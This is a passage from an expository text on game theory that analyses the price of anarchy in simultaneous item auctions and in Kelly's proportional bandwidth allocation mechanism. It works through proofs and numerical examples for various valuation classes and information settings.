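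The next table gives the price of anarchy for $m$ items. The second-price figures assume that nobody bids above her value, a condition that must be defined carefully when there are several items.

| Payment rule and valuations | Pure, known | Mixed, known | Bayes-Nash, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, additive | 1 | 1 | 1.157 |
| First-price, submodular or fractionally subadditive | 1 | 1.582 | 1.582 |
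| First-price, subadditive | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| First-price, complements | 1 | at least √m/2 | at least √m/2 |
| Second-price, submodular or fractionally subadditive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second-price, subadditive | 2 | 2.061 to 4 | 2.061 to 4 |

The first row repeats the results for a single item, because a bidder with an additive valuation can treat each auction on its own.

### Market-clearing prices

In a pure equilibrium of first-price auctions with known valuations, let $p_j$ be the highest bid on item $j$ and $S_i$ the bundle that bidder $i$ wins. *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2011) showed that these prices clear the market, meaning that no bidder $i$ would rather buy a different bundle than $S_i$ at the prices $p_j$. If bidder $i$ preferred another bundle $T$ at these prices, she could bid slightly more than $p_j$ on each item in $T$ and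 nothing on the rest. She would then win $T$ at almost the same prices, so the original bids would not be an equilibrium.

Market-clearing prices make the allocation optimal. If $O_i$ is bidder $i$'s bundle in an optimal allocation, then

$$v_i(S_i)-\sum_{j\in S_i}p_j\;\ge\;v_i(O_i)-\sum_{j\in O_i}p_j.$$

When we add up these inequalities for all bidders, the price of every item appears once on each side and cancels. Welfare in equilibrium is therefore at least the optimal welfare. The argument makes no assumption about the valuations, so it also holds when items are complements. Bikhchandani had already found in 1999 that pure equilibria of these auctions are efficient.

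Conversely, if market-clearing prices exist, they give an equilibrium. All bidders bid exactly these prices on every item, and ties go to the bidder who gets the item in the market-clearing allocation. Nobody can then win an item for less, and nobody wants a different bundle at these prices. Large buyers therefore cannot push prices down by asking for less, as they might in other markets.

But many auctions have no market-clearing prices. Suppose Ann needs both of two items and values the pair at 1, while Ben wants either one and values it at 3/4. At market-clearing prices, Ann would get both items, since that is optimal, and would pay at most 1 in total. At least one item would then cost no more than 1/2, and Ben would want to buy it. This auction therefore has no pure equilibrium, so a pure price of anarchy of 1 does not apply to it. Hassidim and colleagues used a theorem by Simon and Zame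 to show that a mixed equilibrium always exists for some way of breaking ties.

### How randomised bids lose welfare

The proof of efficiency requires Ann to know each item's price, so that she can bid just above her rivals. If they randomise, she must bid before she knows the prices. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (Christodoulou, Kovács and colleagues, 2013) gives examples that show how much efficiency can be lost as a result, even though all valuations are known.

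Their example for submodular valuations places the items on a grid. In the smallest case, the grid is two by two and has four items. Ann gets a value of 1 for each column in which she has at least one item, and Ben gets 1 for each row in which he has at least one. The highest possible total value is 4, reached when Ann gets the two items on one diagonal and Ben gets the other two.

In equilibrium, Ann picks a row at random and bids the same amount on both of its items. Ben picks a column at random and does the same. Each draws the amount from [0, 1/2] and bids at most $x$ with probability $x/(1-x)$. A row and a column always cross at one item, so Ann and Ben bid on three items in total. The fourth goes to a third bidder, who has no use for it. Welfare is always 3, and the ratio is 4/3.

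Ann has no reason to bid on the other row as well. In each column, Ben bids on both items or on neither. If he is there, he bids the same amount on both, so a second bid gives her no better chance of getting past him. If he is not there, one bid is enough. A bid of $x$ wins with probability

$$\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{1}{2(1-x)},$$

so it earns her 1/2 per column whatever amount she picks.

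With $n$ bidders, the example has $n^n$ items on an $n$-dimensional grid, and each item attracts no bid with probability $(1-1/n)^n$. This probability is 30 percent for three bidders, which gives a ratio of 1.42. For large $n$ it approaches $1/e$, and the ratio approaches $e/(e-1)$, or 1.582. Roughgarden and colleagues trace this figure to a 1979 model by Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber in which, unlike in the grid example, each of $n$ bidders may bid on only one of $n$ items.

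For subadditive valuations, the ratio can reach 2 with only two bidders. Suppose there are 100 items. Ann wants only one item and values any of them at 0.1. Ben values the full set at 2 and any smaller bundle at 1. In equilibrium, Ann picks one item at random and bids up to 0.01 on it. Ben bids equally on all the items, and 90 percent of the time he bids 0.

If Ben knew which item Ann had picked, he would outbid her there. Since he does not know, he would have to raise all 100 bids. Bidding 0.01 on everything wins him the full set at a total price of 1, for a payoff of 1. Bidding nothing gets him 99 items for free, which is also worth 1. Ann's bids make him indifferent among all the amounts in between. In general, with $m$ items and a value of $v$ for Ann, the two draw their bids from [0, 1/m] so that

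$$\Pr[\text{Ann's bid}\le x]=\frac{(m-1)x}{1-x},\qquad\Pr[\text{Ben's bid}\le y]=\frac{v-1/m}{v-y}.$$

With 100 items, expected welfare is at most 1.19 instead of 2, a ratio of at least 1.68. If $v=1/\sqrt m$, then as $m$ grows, Ben almost always bids 0, Ann's gain becomes negligible, and the ratio approaches 2.

With independent private valuations, the Bayesian price of anarchy is at most 1.582 for fractionally subadditive valuations and at most 2 for subadditive ones, so no equilibrium is worse than these examples. Since the Bayesian price of anarchy is also at least as high as the figure for mixed equilibria, the two are equal. The increase from the pure to the Bayesian figure therefore comes entirely from randomised bids. With a single item, by contrast, private values cause the entire loss, because randomised bids cause none when values are known.

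### From one auction to many

The upper bound of 1.582 comes from applying single-item deviations to many items at once, as Syrgkanis did for first-price items and fractionally subadditive valuations. Suppose bidder $i$ should get the bundle $O_i$, and let $a_j$ be the supporting values for this bundle. She considers bidding $a_j/2$ on each item in $O_i$ and nothing on the others.

Let $X$ be the set of items she wins this way, and let $p_j$ be the highest bid on item $j$ before the deviation. The items in $X$ are worth at least the sum of their supporting values, and she pays half of that sum. For each item in $O_i$ that she fails to win, $p_j$ is at least $a_j/2$. Her payoff is therefore at least

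$$\sum_{j\in X}\frac{a_j}{2}\;\ge\;\sum_{j\in O_i}\left(\frac{a_j}{2}-p_j\right)=\tfrac12\,v_i(O_i)-\sum_{j\in O_i}p_j.$$

Summing over the bidders shows that their total utility is at least half the optimum minus the seller's revenue. As with a single item, adding the revenue to both sides shows that the price of anarchy is at most 2. Drawing each bid from the distribution used in the single-item case lowers the bound to 1.582. If valuations are private, a bidder does not know which bundle is $O_i$, so she draws imaginary valuations for the others, as drivers do in the routing proof.

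Syrgkanis and Tardos turned this argument into a theorem about auctions in general. They call an auction $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for all valuations, the players have deviations $a_i^*$ such that

$$\sum_iu_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\;\ge\;\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}-\mu R(a)$$

for all actions $a$, where $R(a)$ is the revenue. The price of anarchy is then at most $\max(1,\mu)/\lambda$, with known valuations or with independent private ones. The difference from the definition for games is that revenue replaces welfare on the right-hand side. The first-price auction of one item is smooth with $\lambda=1-1/e$ and $\mu=1$.

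By their composition theorem, any number of simultaneous $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth auctions together form one $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth auction if valuations are fractionally subadditive across the auctions. The bound therefore does not get worse as the number of auctions grows. In the proof, each bidder takes the supporting values for her optimal outcome and acts in each auction as if it were the only one and her value there were the supporting value. Her true value for whatever she wins is at least the sum of its supporting values, so adding the inequalities for the separate auctions gives the inequality for the combined auction.

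The auctions can use different rules. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays her bid, even if she loses. Suppose the bidder with the highest value $v$ draws her bid uniformly from $[0,v]$. She pays $v/2$ on average and beats a highest bid of $p$ with probability at least $1-p/v$, so she earns at least $v/2-p$ in expectation. The all-pay auction is therefore smooth with $\lambda=1/2$ and $\mu=1$. In any mixture of first-price and all-pay auctions, a bidder can use the appropriate deviation in each, and the ratio for the whole market is at most 2.

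The guarantee is weaker if the auctions take place one after another, because a deviating bidder has to behave as usual until her item comes up and may win and pay for other items in the meantime. Syrgkanis and Tardos showed that $\mu$ then increases by 1, provided that each bidder's value equals the value of the best single outcome she obtains. For first-price items, the bound doubles to 3.16.

### Drawing bids from the prices

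Supporting values do not always exist for subadditive valuations, and the gap can be large. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden's example, in the case of 1,023 items, has 1,023 overlapping groups of 512 items each, with every item in 512 of the groups. The value of a bundle is the smallest number of groups that together contain all of its items. It takes ten groups to cover everything, so the full set is worth 10. Each group is worth 1, so the supporting values of its items could add up to at most 1. Adding up these limits over all the groups counts each item 512 times, so the supporting values for the full set could total at most 1023/512, or just under 2.

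For subadditive bidders, supporting values for $m$ items can always reach a fraction $1/H_m$ of a bundle's value, where $H_m=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$ is roughly the natural logarithm of $m$. Early bounds therefore grew with the logarithm of the number of items.

Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, removed the logarithm by letting the bidder's deviation depend on the prices she expects. Suppose she wants the bundle $O$, and let $D$ be the distribution of the highest competing bids $p$ on its items. She draws her own bids $b$ from the same distribution, independently of $p$. Write $v(b,p)$ for the value of the items she wins with bids $b$ against prices $p$. If we leave ties aside, every item in $O$ is either one where $b$ is higher or one where $p$ is higher. These two sets together make up $O$, so subadditivity gives

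$$v(b,p)+v(p,b)\;\ge\;v(O).$$

Both bids and prices come from $D$, so exchanging them changes nothing on average. The two terms on the left have the same expectation, which must be at least $v(O)/2$. Her payments are at most the sum of her bids, and on average this equals the sum of the prices. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

$$\tfrac12\,v(O)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\in O}p_j.$$

This is the same inequality as with supporting values, and the rest of the proof again gives a ratio of 2. If valuations are private, the bidder first draws imaginary valuations for the others, uses them to choose the bundle $O$, and then draws her bids for it.

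This proof does not fit the smoothness framework, which requires an inequality to hold for all actions the other players might take, with a deviation that does not depend on those actions. Here the deviation depends on how the others bid in the particular equilibrium. If they bid differently, the distribution $D$ might no longer be a good guide to the prices. The proof still works because the equilibrium fixes $D$ and the bidder is assumed to know it. She does not need to know the actual prices, so the argument also covers randomised bids and private valuations.

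Christodoulou and colleagues extended the argument to all auctions in which the highest bidder wins and each player's payment depends only on her own bid. Separate all-pay auctions therefore have a price of anarchy of exactly 2 for subadditive valuations, the same as first-price auctions. Roughgarden proved that no simple auction can guarantee a price of anarchy below 2 for subadditive valuations or below 1.582 for fractionally subadditive ones. His proof uses limits on how well any procedure with little communication can allocate the items.

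### Second-price items and overbidding

As in the auction of advertising slots, second-price payments allow arbitrarily bad equilibria unless a rule excludes overbidding. Feldman and colleagues distinguish two versions of this rule for bundles. Under strong no-overbidding, a player's bids on the items in any bundle add up to no more than her value for the bundle. Under weak no-overbidding, her bids on the items she wins add up, on average, to no more than her value for those items.

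Suppose Ann needs one of two items and values it at 1. Ben has an additive valuation and values one item at 0.9 and the other at 1.1, but Ann does not know which is which. Ben bids his values. Ann does best by bidding 0.95 on both items, which always wins her the cheaper one for 0.9. Her bids total 1.9 for a pair she values at 1, so they break the strong rule, but they satisfy the weak rule because she never wins both.

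A bidder loses nothing by following the rule when there is a single item, but with several items either version can exclude her best response. Assuming instead that bidders avoid strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another does not prevent large welfare losses. Feldman and colleagues describe an equilibrium with $n$ bidders who all meet this condition, yet welfare is about 2 when it could be $n$. One bidder who needs only one item bids her full value on $n-1$ items and wins them all for free, while the others compete for the remaining item.

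With fractionally subadditive valuations and no overbidding, the price of anarchy is 2 in both settings. A bidder does not need to shade her bid when she pays only the second-highest one, so she can consider bidding her full supporting values $a_j$ on her optimal bundle $O_i$. She pays at most $p_j$ for each item she wins, and for every item she loses, $p_j$ is at least $a_j$. This gives

$$u_i\;\ge\;v_i(O_i)-\sum_{j\in O_i}p_j.$$

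Adding up the inequalities shows that the bidders' total payoff is at least the optimum minus the sum of the highest bids. Those bids add up to at most the welfare $W$, because nobody overbids. Hence $W\ge\mathrm{OPT}-W$, and the ratio is at most 2. The deviation does not depend on the prices, so the bound also holds for randomised bids and, if each bidder uses imaginary valuations for the others to choose the deviation, for independent private valuations. Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira introduced this argument in 2008.

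Even with known valuations, a pure equilibrium can have only half the optimal welfare, which gives a price of anarchy of at least 2. In an example by Bhawalkar and Roughgarden, Ann values item A at 1, item B at 2 and both together at 2. Ben values A at 2, B at 1 and both together at 2. Ann bids 1 on A, Ben bids 1 on B, and each bids 0 on the other item. Each wins the item they like less and pays nothing, so welfare is 2 instead of 4. Ann would gain nothing by also taking B, because it would add 1 to her value and she would have to pay 1. Ben's bid on B costs him nothing with second-price payments, but with first-price payments he would lower it to save money, and Ann could then take B cheaply.

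### When a bidder cannot tell which item is expensive

Bhawalkar and Roughgarden showed that the pure price of anarchy is also 2 for subadditive valuations. If Ann knows the prices of the items in her optimal bundle $O$, she can find the largest set $T$ of items in $O$ whose value to her is at most their total price. She bids nothing on $T$ and exactly the price on every other item in $O$. These bids respect the strong rule, because if some bundle in $O$ outside $T$ were priced at or above its value, subadditivity would let her add it to $T$, contradicting the choice of $T$ as the largest such set. Compared with buying all of $O$, she gives up at most $v(T)$ in value and saves at least as much in payments, so her payoff is again at least $v(O)$ minus the sum of the prices.

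Ann can't use this deviation when she is uncertain about the prices, because it depends on what they actually are. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden constructed an example in which this uncertainty makes the ratio exceed 2. Eight items form two groups of four, one belonging to Ann and one to Ben. Each item in a bidder's own group is worth 0.24 to her with probability 97 percent and 0.521 otherwise, and these values are private and additive. In the other group, one to three items are together worth 1 to her, and all four are together worth 2. A bidder benefits from only one of the two groups, whichever is worth more to her.

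In equilibrium, each bids their true values on their own group and nothing on the other. They get their own groups for free, and expected welfare is 1.987 instead of the 4 they would reach by swapping groups, a ratio of 2.013. To get Ben's group, Ann can bid just over 0.24 on each of the four items, but the strong rule prevents her from bidding 0.521 on more than one. She therefore wins all four only if Ben's values are all low, which happens with probability 89 percent. Her expected payoff would be 0.954, slightly less than the 0.96 or more she earns in equilibrium. If she knew that Ben's values were all low, she would earn 2 − 0.96 = 1.04 by taking his group, and these bids would no longer be an equilibrium.

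Feldman and colleagues found a slightly worse case with two groups of three items. In a bidder's own group, one random item is worth 0.85 to her and the other two are worth 0.06 each. In the other group, any one or two items are worth 1 in total, and all three are worth 2. Again both bidders bid only on their own groups, so welfare is 1.94 instead of 4, a ratio of 2.061. Ann knows that Ben's bids add up to 0.97, but not which item is the expensive one. If she knew, she could take all three and earn 1.03 instead of 0.97. Since she doesn't, she could gain by deviating only if she bid 0.85 on at least two of the items, which would break both versions of the rule against overbidding.

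The same ratio of 2.061 is possible with known valuations if bidders randomise. Suppose everyone knows that each bidder values their own group at 0.85 for one item, 0.91 for two and 0.97 for three. Each bidder picks one item of their own group at random, bids 0.85 on it and bids 0.06 on each of the other two. These bids respect the strong rule, and all three choices earn 0.97. The other bidder faces the same uncertainty about prices as before, so this is a mixed equilibrium with the same welfare. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden describe the gap as "an unusual separation from the full-information model", but the separation is between pure equilibria and equilibria with uncertain prices, and private valuations are only one possible source of that uncertainty.

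The upper bound of 4 comes from a version of the drawn-price deviation. The bidder draws a set of prices and removes a set $T$ as above, so that her bids respect the rule. She still gets at least half the value of her bundle, minus the expected prices. The highest bids do not cancel, because they are not the seller's revenue here, but they add up to at most the welfare, so $W\ge\frac12\mathrm{OPT}-W$.

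### Correlated valuations

The proofs of the bounds of 1.582, 2 and 4 for private valuations of bundles all use imaginary valuations to choose a bundle, so they require the valuations to be independent. With correlated valuations, the ratio has no upper limit, even if each bidder wants only one item. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden showed this for items sold in second-price auctions, using an example that resembles the routing game with hidden private links. Their example has $n$ pairs of bidders, and the ratio grows at least in proportion to $n^{1/4}$.

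Suppose there are $n=10{,}000$ pairs of bidders. The auction sells 100 common items, chosen at random, and one reserved item for each pair. The first bidder in each pair has a value of 1 for any of the common items or for the pair's reserved item, and these 101 items look alike to her. The second bidder values only the reserved item, at 0.1, and bids 0.1 on it. Because the first bidder may not overbid, she can bid more than 0.1 on at most nine items, so she wins the reserved item at most about 10 percent of the time. Total welfare is therefore at most about 2,100, compared with 10,000 if every first bidder got her reserved item.

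With first-price payments, no rule stops her from bidding 0.1 on every item. Feldman and colleagues therefore changed the example to make this expensive. Occasionally, the other bidders in the group want nothing, so she faces no competition for the items that interest her. If she has bid on many items, she wins and pays for all of them, although she needs only one. This risk keeps the number of serious bids low, and the ratio grows at least in proportion to $n^{1/6}$.

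### Items that are worth more together

Complements create a similar risk even when all valuations are known, because a bidder who needs a whole set may win and pay for only part of it. Hassidim and colleagues study $m$ items arranged in a square grid with $\sqrt m$ rows and columns. Each row and each column has its own bidder, who values the full set of items in it at $\sqrt m$ and anything less at zero. With 100 items, the optimal welfare is 100, since all ten row bidders can be satisfied at once. A pure equilibrium achieves this when everyone bids 1 on each item they want and ties go to the row bidders.

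In a mixed equilibrium of the same auction, every bidder draws one amount between 0 and 1 and bids it on all the items in their set. A row bidder gets her full row only if she outbids every column bidder, and vice versa. The bidders who get their full set are therefore those ranked above the highest bidder from the opposite side. Going down the ranking, each next bidder is at least as likely to come from the opposite side as from the same one, so on average at most two bidders get their full set. Expected welfare with 100 items is therefore at most 20, and in general the ratio is at least $\sqrt m/2$.

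Efficient equilibria may not exist either. Suppose one bidder values the full set of $m$ items at 1 and another wants any single item, which it values at $\sqrt{(\log m)/m}$. Hassidim and colleagues proved that even the best equilibrium in this example falls short of the optimum by a factor of at least $\frac13\sqrt{m/\log m}$. The second bidder can place small bids on a few random items, and the first cannot afford bids high enough to secure every item. For arbitrary known valuations, Hassidim and colleagues showed that this factor is at most $4m$. Their bound for private valuations also grows with the number of bidders, so it remains unclear whether the worst case with complements is worse when valuations are private.

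The composition theorem rules out complements only between different auctions, so a seller can partly avoid the problem by putting complementary items in the same auction and letting participants bid on bundles. Syrgkanis and Tardos analysed Lucier and Borodin's first-price version of such an auction, which accepts bids one by one in a greedy order. If each auction sells at most $k$ items, the price of anarchy for the whole market is at most about $\sqrt k+0.58$, with known or independent private valuations. For items in groups of four, this bound is about 2.58, however many groups there are.

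## Dividing bandwidth in proportion to bids

An auction gives each item to a single bidder, but a network operator can split a link's bandwidth in any ratio. Under the proportional mechanism, which Kelly proposed in 1997, each player's share of a link equals her share of the total bids on it. If players know each other's valuations and these are concave, the price of anarchy is 4/3 for any number of links. If valuations are private, the price of anarchy grows without limit as the number of links rises, even when the valuations are independent. In separate item auctions, randomised bids accounted for most of the increase from the pure to the Bayesian price of anarchy. Under the proportional mechanism, players have no reason to randomise, so the whole increase comes from private valuations.

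### Bids that set the price

Players share one link with a capacity of 1. Player $i$ bids an amount $b_i$ and pays it in full. If the bids total $B$, she gets the share $x_i=b_i/B$, and her payoff is $v_i(x_i)-b_i$. The price per unit of bandwidth is therefore $B$ for everyone. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) lists bandwidth and task scheduling in cloud computing among the uses of such mechanisms. Economists study the same rule as a raffle, in which a player's chance of winning is her share of the tickets.

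A valuation is concave if each extra unit of bandwidth adds at most as much value as the unit before. Kelly showed that the mechanism is efficient if players have concave valuations and treat the price as fixed. Each player then buys bandwidth until one more unit is worth the price to her. All players who get any bandwidth therefore value an extra unit equally, and no transfer between them could raise welfare.

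A large player, however, will notice that her own bid raises the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, analysed what happens when players take this into account. If a player increases her bid by a small amount $\varepsilon$, her share grows by $\varepsilon(1-x_i)/B$. At equilibrium the extra value must equal the extra payment, so

$$v_i'(x_i)\,(1-x_i)=B\quad\text{if }x_i>0,\qquad v_i'(0)\le B\quad\text{if }x_i=0.$$

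A player who holds half the link gains only half as much bandwidth from an extra unit of money as a tiny player does. Large players therefore bid too little. With two or more players and known valuations, a single link has exactly one equilibrium, so the players cannot avoid the loss by choosing a better equilibrium.

The table gives the price of anarchy for the relevant kinds of valuation. "Subadditive" means the same as in the item auctions, but applies to shares of links instead of whole items.

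| Valuations | Pure or mixed, known | Bayes-Nash, independent |
|---|---|---|
| Concave, one link | 4/3 | between 1.36 and 2 |
| Concave, $m$ links | 4/3 | between $(\sqrt m+1)/2$ and $m+1$ |
| Subadditive, any number of links | 2 | 2 |

### One large player against a crowd

Suppose Ann values the link at 1 per unit, while many small players each value it at $d$ per unit, with $d$ between 0 and 1. In the optimum, Ann gets the whole link and welfare is 1.

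In equilibrium each small player has a share close to 0, so her condition reduces to $B=d$. Ann's condition is $1-x=B$, so she gets the share $1-d$ and leaves $d$ to the crowd. Welfare is

$$(1-d)\cdot1+d\cdot d=1-d+d^2.$$

This is lowest at $d=1/2$, where it equals 3/4 and the ratio is 4/3. Ann and the crowd each bid 1/4 in total and split the link evenly. To raise her share from 1/2 to 3/4, Ann would have to triple her bid to 3/4. She would pay 1/2 more for extra bandwidth that is worth only 1/4 to her.

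The crowd does not have to be very large. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2018) gives a version in which ten small players, who each value the link at 10/19 per unit, bring welfare down to 0.763. If Ann faces only one rival, welfare is at least 0.828.

Johari and Tsitsiklis showed that no concave valuations lead to a larger loss. They replace each player's valuation with a straight line. Let $g_i=v_i'(x_i)$ be the slope of player $i$'s valuation at her equilibrium share $x_i$. The tangent at that point is $c_i+g_ix$, where $c_i\ge0$ because the valuation is concave and never negative. The equilibrium condition depends on her valuation only through this slope, so the same bids remain an equilibrium if her valuation is $g_ix$.

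The change can only make the ratio worse. The tangents lie on or above the original valuations, so the original optimum is at most $g_m+\sum_ic_i$, where $m$ is the player with the steepest slope. Equilibrium welfare is exactly $\sum_ig_ix_i+\sum_ic_i$. Removing the same amount, $\sum_ic_i$, from both can only raise the ratio, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{W}\;\le\;\frac{g_m}{\sum_ig_ix_i}.$$

Johari and Tsitsiklis finished the proof with a linear program. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, give a shorter ending. By the equilibrium condition, $g_m=B/(1-x_m)$, and every other player with a positive share has a slope of at least $B$. Hence

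$$\frac{g_m}{\sum_ig_ix_i}\;\le\;\frac{g_m}{g_mx_m+B(1-x_m)}=\frac{1}{x_m+(1-x_m)^2}=\frac{1}{1-x_m+x_m^2}\;\le\;\frac43.$$

The proof uses the slope of each player's valuation at her exact share. If her rivals' bids are uncertain, so is her share, and no single straight line can replace her valuation. The argument therefore does not extend to private valuations.

In the same paper, Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis propose rules that reduce the loss. Each bidder's share is proportional to $b_i^{1/\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which favours high bids, and everyone still pays the same price per unit. With known valuations, the price of anarchy is $(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2/(1+2\sqrt\alpha)$, which is 4/3 for Kelly's rule ($\alpha=1$), 1.125 for $\alpha=1/4$, and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks. The proof again uses exact slopes.

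### Routes over several links

Most connections in a network use more than one link. A player who sends data along a fixed route bids separately on each link, and her smallest share limits her speed. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the ratio is still at most 4/3 here. The bound also holds when a player's value is any concave function of her shares on all the links. For example, the links could represent raw materials, and the players could be factories that need several of them at once.

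This extension needs one more rule. If nobody else bids on a link, Ann gets all of it for any positive bid, so a smaller bid is always better and no best bid exists. Johari and Tsitsiklis therefore let a player request bandwidth for free on a link that receives no other bids. With this rule, an equilibrium always exists when valuations are known.

### A hidden rival on one of 100 links

In their paper on the proportional mechanism, Christodoulou and colleagues constructed a two-player game in which private valuations cause a much larger loss. In network terms, Ann sends data along a route of 100 links, each with a capacity of 1. Her value is her speed, which is the smallest of her 100 shares. Ben needs only one of these links and values it at 0.1 per unit. Each link is equally likely to be the one he needs, and Ann does not know which it is.

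Ann should always get the whole route, which gives a welfare of 1. In equilibrium, however, she bids 1/1210, or about 0.0008, on every link, and Ben bids 1/121, or about 0.0083, on the link he needs. He outbids her there by a factor of ten and gets 10/11 of the link. Ann has the other 99 links to herself, but her speed is only 1/11. Expected welfare is therefore

$$\frac1{11}+\frac{10}{11}\cdot0.1=\frac2{11}\approx0.18,$$

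and the ratio is 5.5.

To check Ben's bid, let $a$ be Ann's bid on his link. If Ben bids $b$, his payoff is $0.1\,b/(a+b)-b$, which is highest when $(a+b)^2=0.1a$. The bids above satisfy this condition, since $a+b$ is 1/110 and both sides equal 1/12100.

Now suppose Ann bids $a_1,\dots,a_{100}$. Only the link that Ben uses limits her speed, and each link has a probability of 1/100 of being that one. Her expected payoff is

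$$\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left(\frac1{100}\cdot\frac{a_j}{a_j+1/121}-a_j\right).$$

Each term is highest when $a_j+1/121=1/110$, which gives $a_j=1/1210$. So Ann has no better choice either.

Ann's payoff has the same form as if she were playing 100 separate games and valued each link at only 0.01 per unit. In each game she faces a version of Ben who values the link at 0.1 per unit. Two players who value a link at constant amounts per unit divide it in the ratio of those amounts, so Ben gets ten times as much as Ann. Each separate game has only one equilibrium. Therefore, if Ann can have uncontested links for free, the whole game also has only this one, and the players have no better equilibrium to move to.

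If Ann instead knows which link Ben needs, she can have the other 99 links for free and bid only on the contested one. She values that link at 1 per unit, ten times as much as Ben does, so she gets 10/11 of it.

| | Ben's link known | Ben's link hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's total bids | 0.0826 | 0.0826 |
| Ann's bid on Ben's link | 0.0826 | 0.0008 |
| Ben's bid | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Ann's share of Ben's link | 10/11 | 1/11 |
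| Ann's payoff | 0.826 | 0.008 |
| Ben's payoff | 0.0008 | 0.083 |
| Welfare | 0.918 | 0.182 |

Ann spends the same amount in both cases, and Ben's bid is the same. The only difference is that Ann has to spread her money over 100 links instead of putting it all on one. Bidding 0.0826 on every link would protect her whole route, but it would cost 8.26, and the route is worth only 1 to her. Ben's payoff is a hundred times higher when Ann does not know which link he needs.

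With $m$ links and a value of $1/\sqrt m$ for Ben, Ann's speed is $1/(\sqrt m+1)$ and welfare is $2/(\sqrt m+1)$. The ratio is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt m+1}{2},$$

which has no upper limit. If Ann knew Ben's link, welfare would approach the optimum as $m$ grows. Ben's value of $1/\sqrt m$ is close to the worst possible choice. If it were much higher, the bandwidth he took would add more to welfare, and if it were much lower, he would take less of it.

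The prior is independent because Ann's valuation is certain. In the routing game with hidden private links, the types were correlated, and most of the loss came from dispersed information. Here, a planner who wrote the bidding rules in advance could reach the full optimum by telling Ben never to bid, since the optimal allocation does not depend on which link he needs. Ann needs to know his link only to defend her route against him.

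### Why players do not randomise

In the separate item auctions, players with known valuations could create the same kind of uncertainty by randomising their bids, but this cannot happen under the proportional mechanism when valuations are concave.

Suppose the others bid a total of 0.2 on a link, and Ann bids either 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. She gets either 1/3 or 3/5 of the link, which averages 0.467. A fixed bid of 0.175 would get her the same average share and cost less than her average bid of 0.2. This is because her share is a strictly concave function of her bid, so each additional unit of money buys less bandwidth than the previous one.

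This argument also works if the others randomise and if Ann bids on several links. On any link where her bid varies, she can replace two possible bids with one slightly below their average, close enough that she gets at least the average of the two shares, whatever the others bid. Her valuation is concave and never falls when she gets more bandwidth, so the new allocation is worth at least as much to her as the two old ones on average. She also pays less than the average of the two bids, so they cannot both have been best responses.

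Every mixed equilibrium with known valuations is therefore pure, so the bound of 4/3 applies to it. Caragiannis and Voudouris proved this for one link and showed that private valuations give players no reason to randomise either. The hidden-link game therefore separates the two sources of uncertainty, because Ann can be unsure about Ben's bids only if she is unsure about his valuation.

The game also shows that a smoothness argument cannot prove the bound of 4/3 for several links. If it could, the bound would also hold for independent private valuations by the extension theorem, but no constant bound exists there.

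### Complements in concave valuations

For a single link, a concave valuation that starts at zero is subadditive. If Ann has such a valuation, a third of a given amount of bandwidth is worth at least a third as much to her as the whole amount, and the other two thirds are worth at least two thirds as much. The separate values of the two parts therefore add up to at least the value of the whole.

With several links, concavity limits what Ann gains by enlarging all her shares in the same proportion, but the links can still be complements. Her valuation is concave, since half of every link on her route gives her half the speed. Yet she can't send anything with only the first link, or with only the other 99, although all 100 together are worth 1.

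Ben's small bid does so much damage because a low share on one link makes Ann's bandwidth on the other 99 almost worthless. If valuations are subadditive, losing a link reduces a player's value by at most what that link is worth on its own. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is then at most 2, for any number of links and for both known and independent private valuations. Syrgkanis and Tardos had earlier proved a bound of 3.73 for a smaller class of valuations.

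### Swapping a player's bids with her rivals' bids

The proof adapts the deviation that Feldman and colleagues used for indivisible items, in which a player draws her bids from the distribution of the prices she faces. Let $p_j$ be the total of the other players' bids on link $j$, and let $o_j$ be the player's share of that link in the optimum. She draws $q=(q_1,\dots,q_m)$ from the same distribution as $p=(p_1,\dots,p_m)$, independently of $p$, and bids $o_jq_j$ on each link $j$.

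In the simplest case there is one link, and she should get all of it. She then bids $q$ against $p$ and gets the share $q/(q+p)$. It is equally likely that the two numbers were swapped, in which case her share would be $p/(p+q)$. The two shares add up to the whole link, so by subadditivity she gets at least half its value on average.

In general, her expected value is the same if we exchange $p$ and $q$. The average of the two expressions is therefore also her expected value, and subadditivity gives

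$$\mathbb{E}\,v\!\left(\frac{o_jq_j}{o_jq_j+p_j}\right)_{\!j}\;\ge\;\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\,v\!\left(\frac{o_jq_j}{o_jq_j+p_j}+\frac{o_jp_j}{o_jp_j+q_j}\right)_{\!j}\;\ge\;\frac12\,v(o).$$

The last step holds because $o_j$ is at most 1. Both denominators are therefore at most $p_j+q_j$, and the two fractions sum to at least $o_j$.

On average she pays $\sum_jo_j\,\mathbb{E}\,p_j$, because $q$ has the same distribution as $p$. At equilibrium her payoff is thus at least

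$$\tfrac12\,v(o)-\sum_jo_j\,\mathbb{E}\,p_j.$$

The players' optimal shares of each link sum to 1, so when we add up these inequalities, the subtracted terms total at most the expected sum of all bids. As in the item auctions, the ratio is therefore at most 2. With private valuations, each player computes her optimal shares from imaginary valuations for the others, so the proof needs independent valuations.

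To use this deviation in the hidden-link game, Ann would pick a link at random and bid 1/121 on it. If Ben needed that link, she would get half of it. Otherwise she would get none of the link he needed, and her speed would be zero. The expected value of the deviation is therefore 1/200 instead of at least 1/2.

### Why the bound for subadditive valuations is exact

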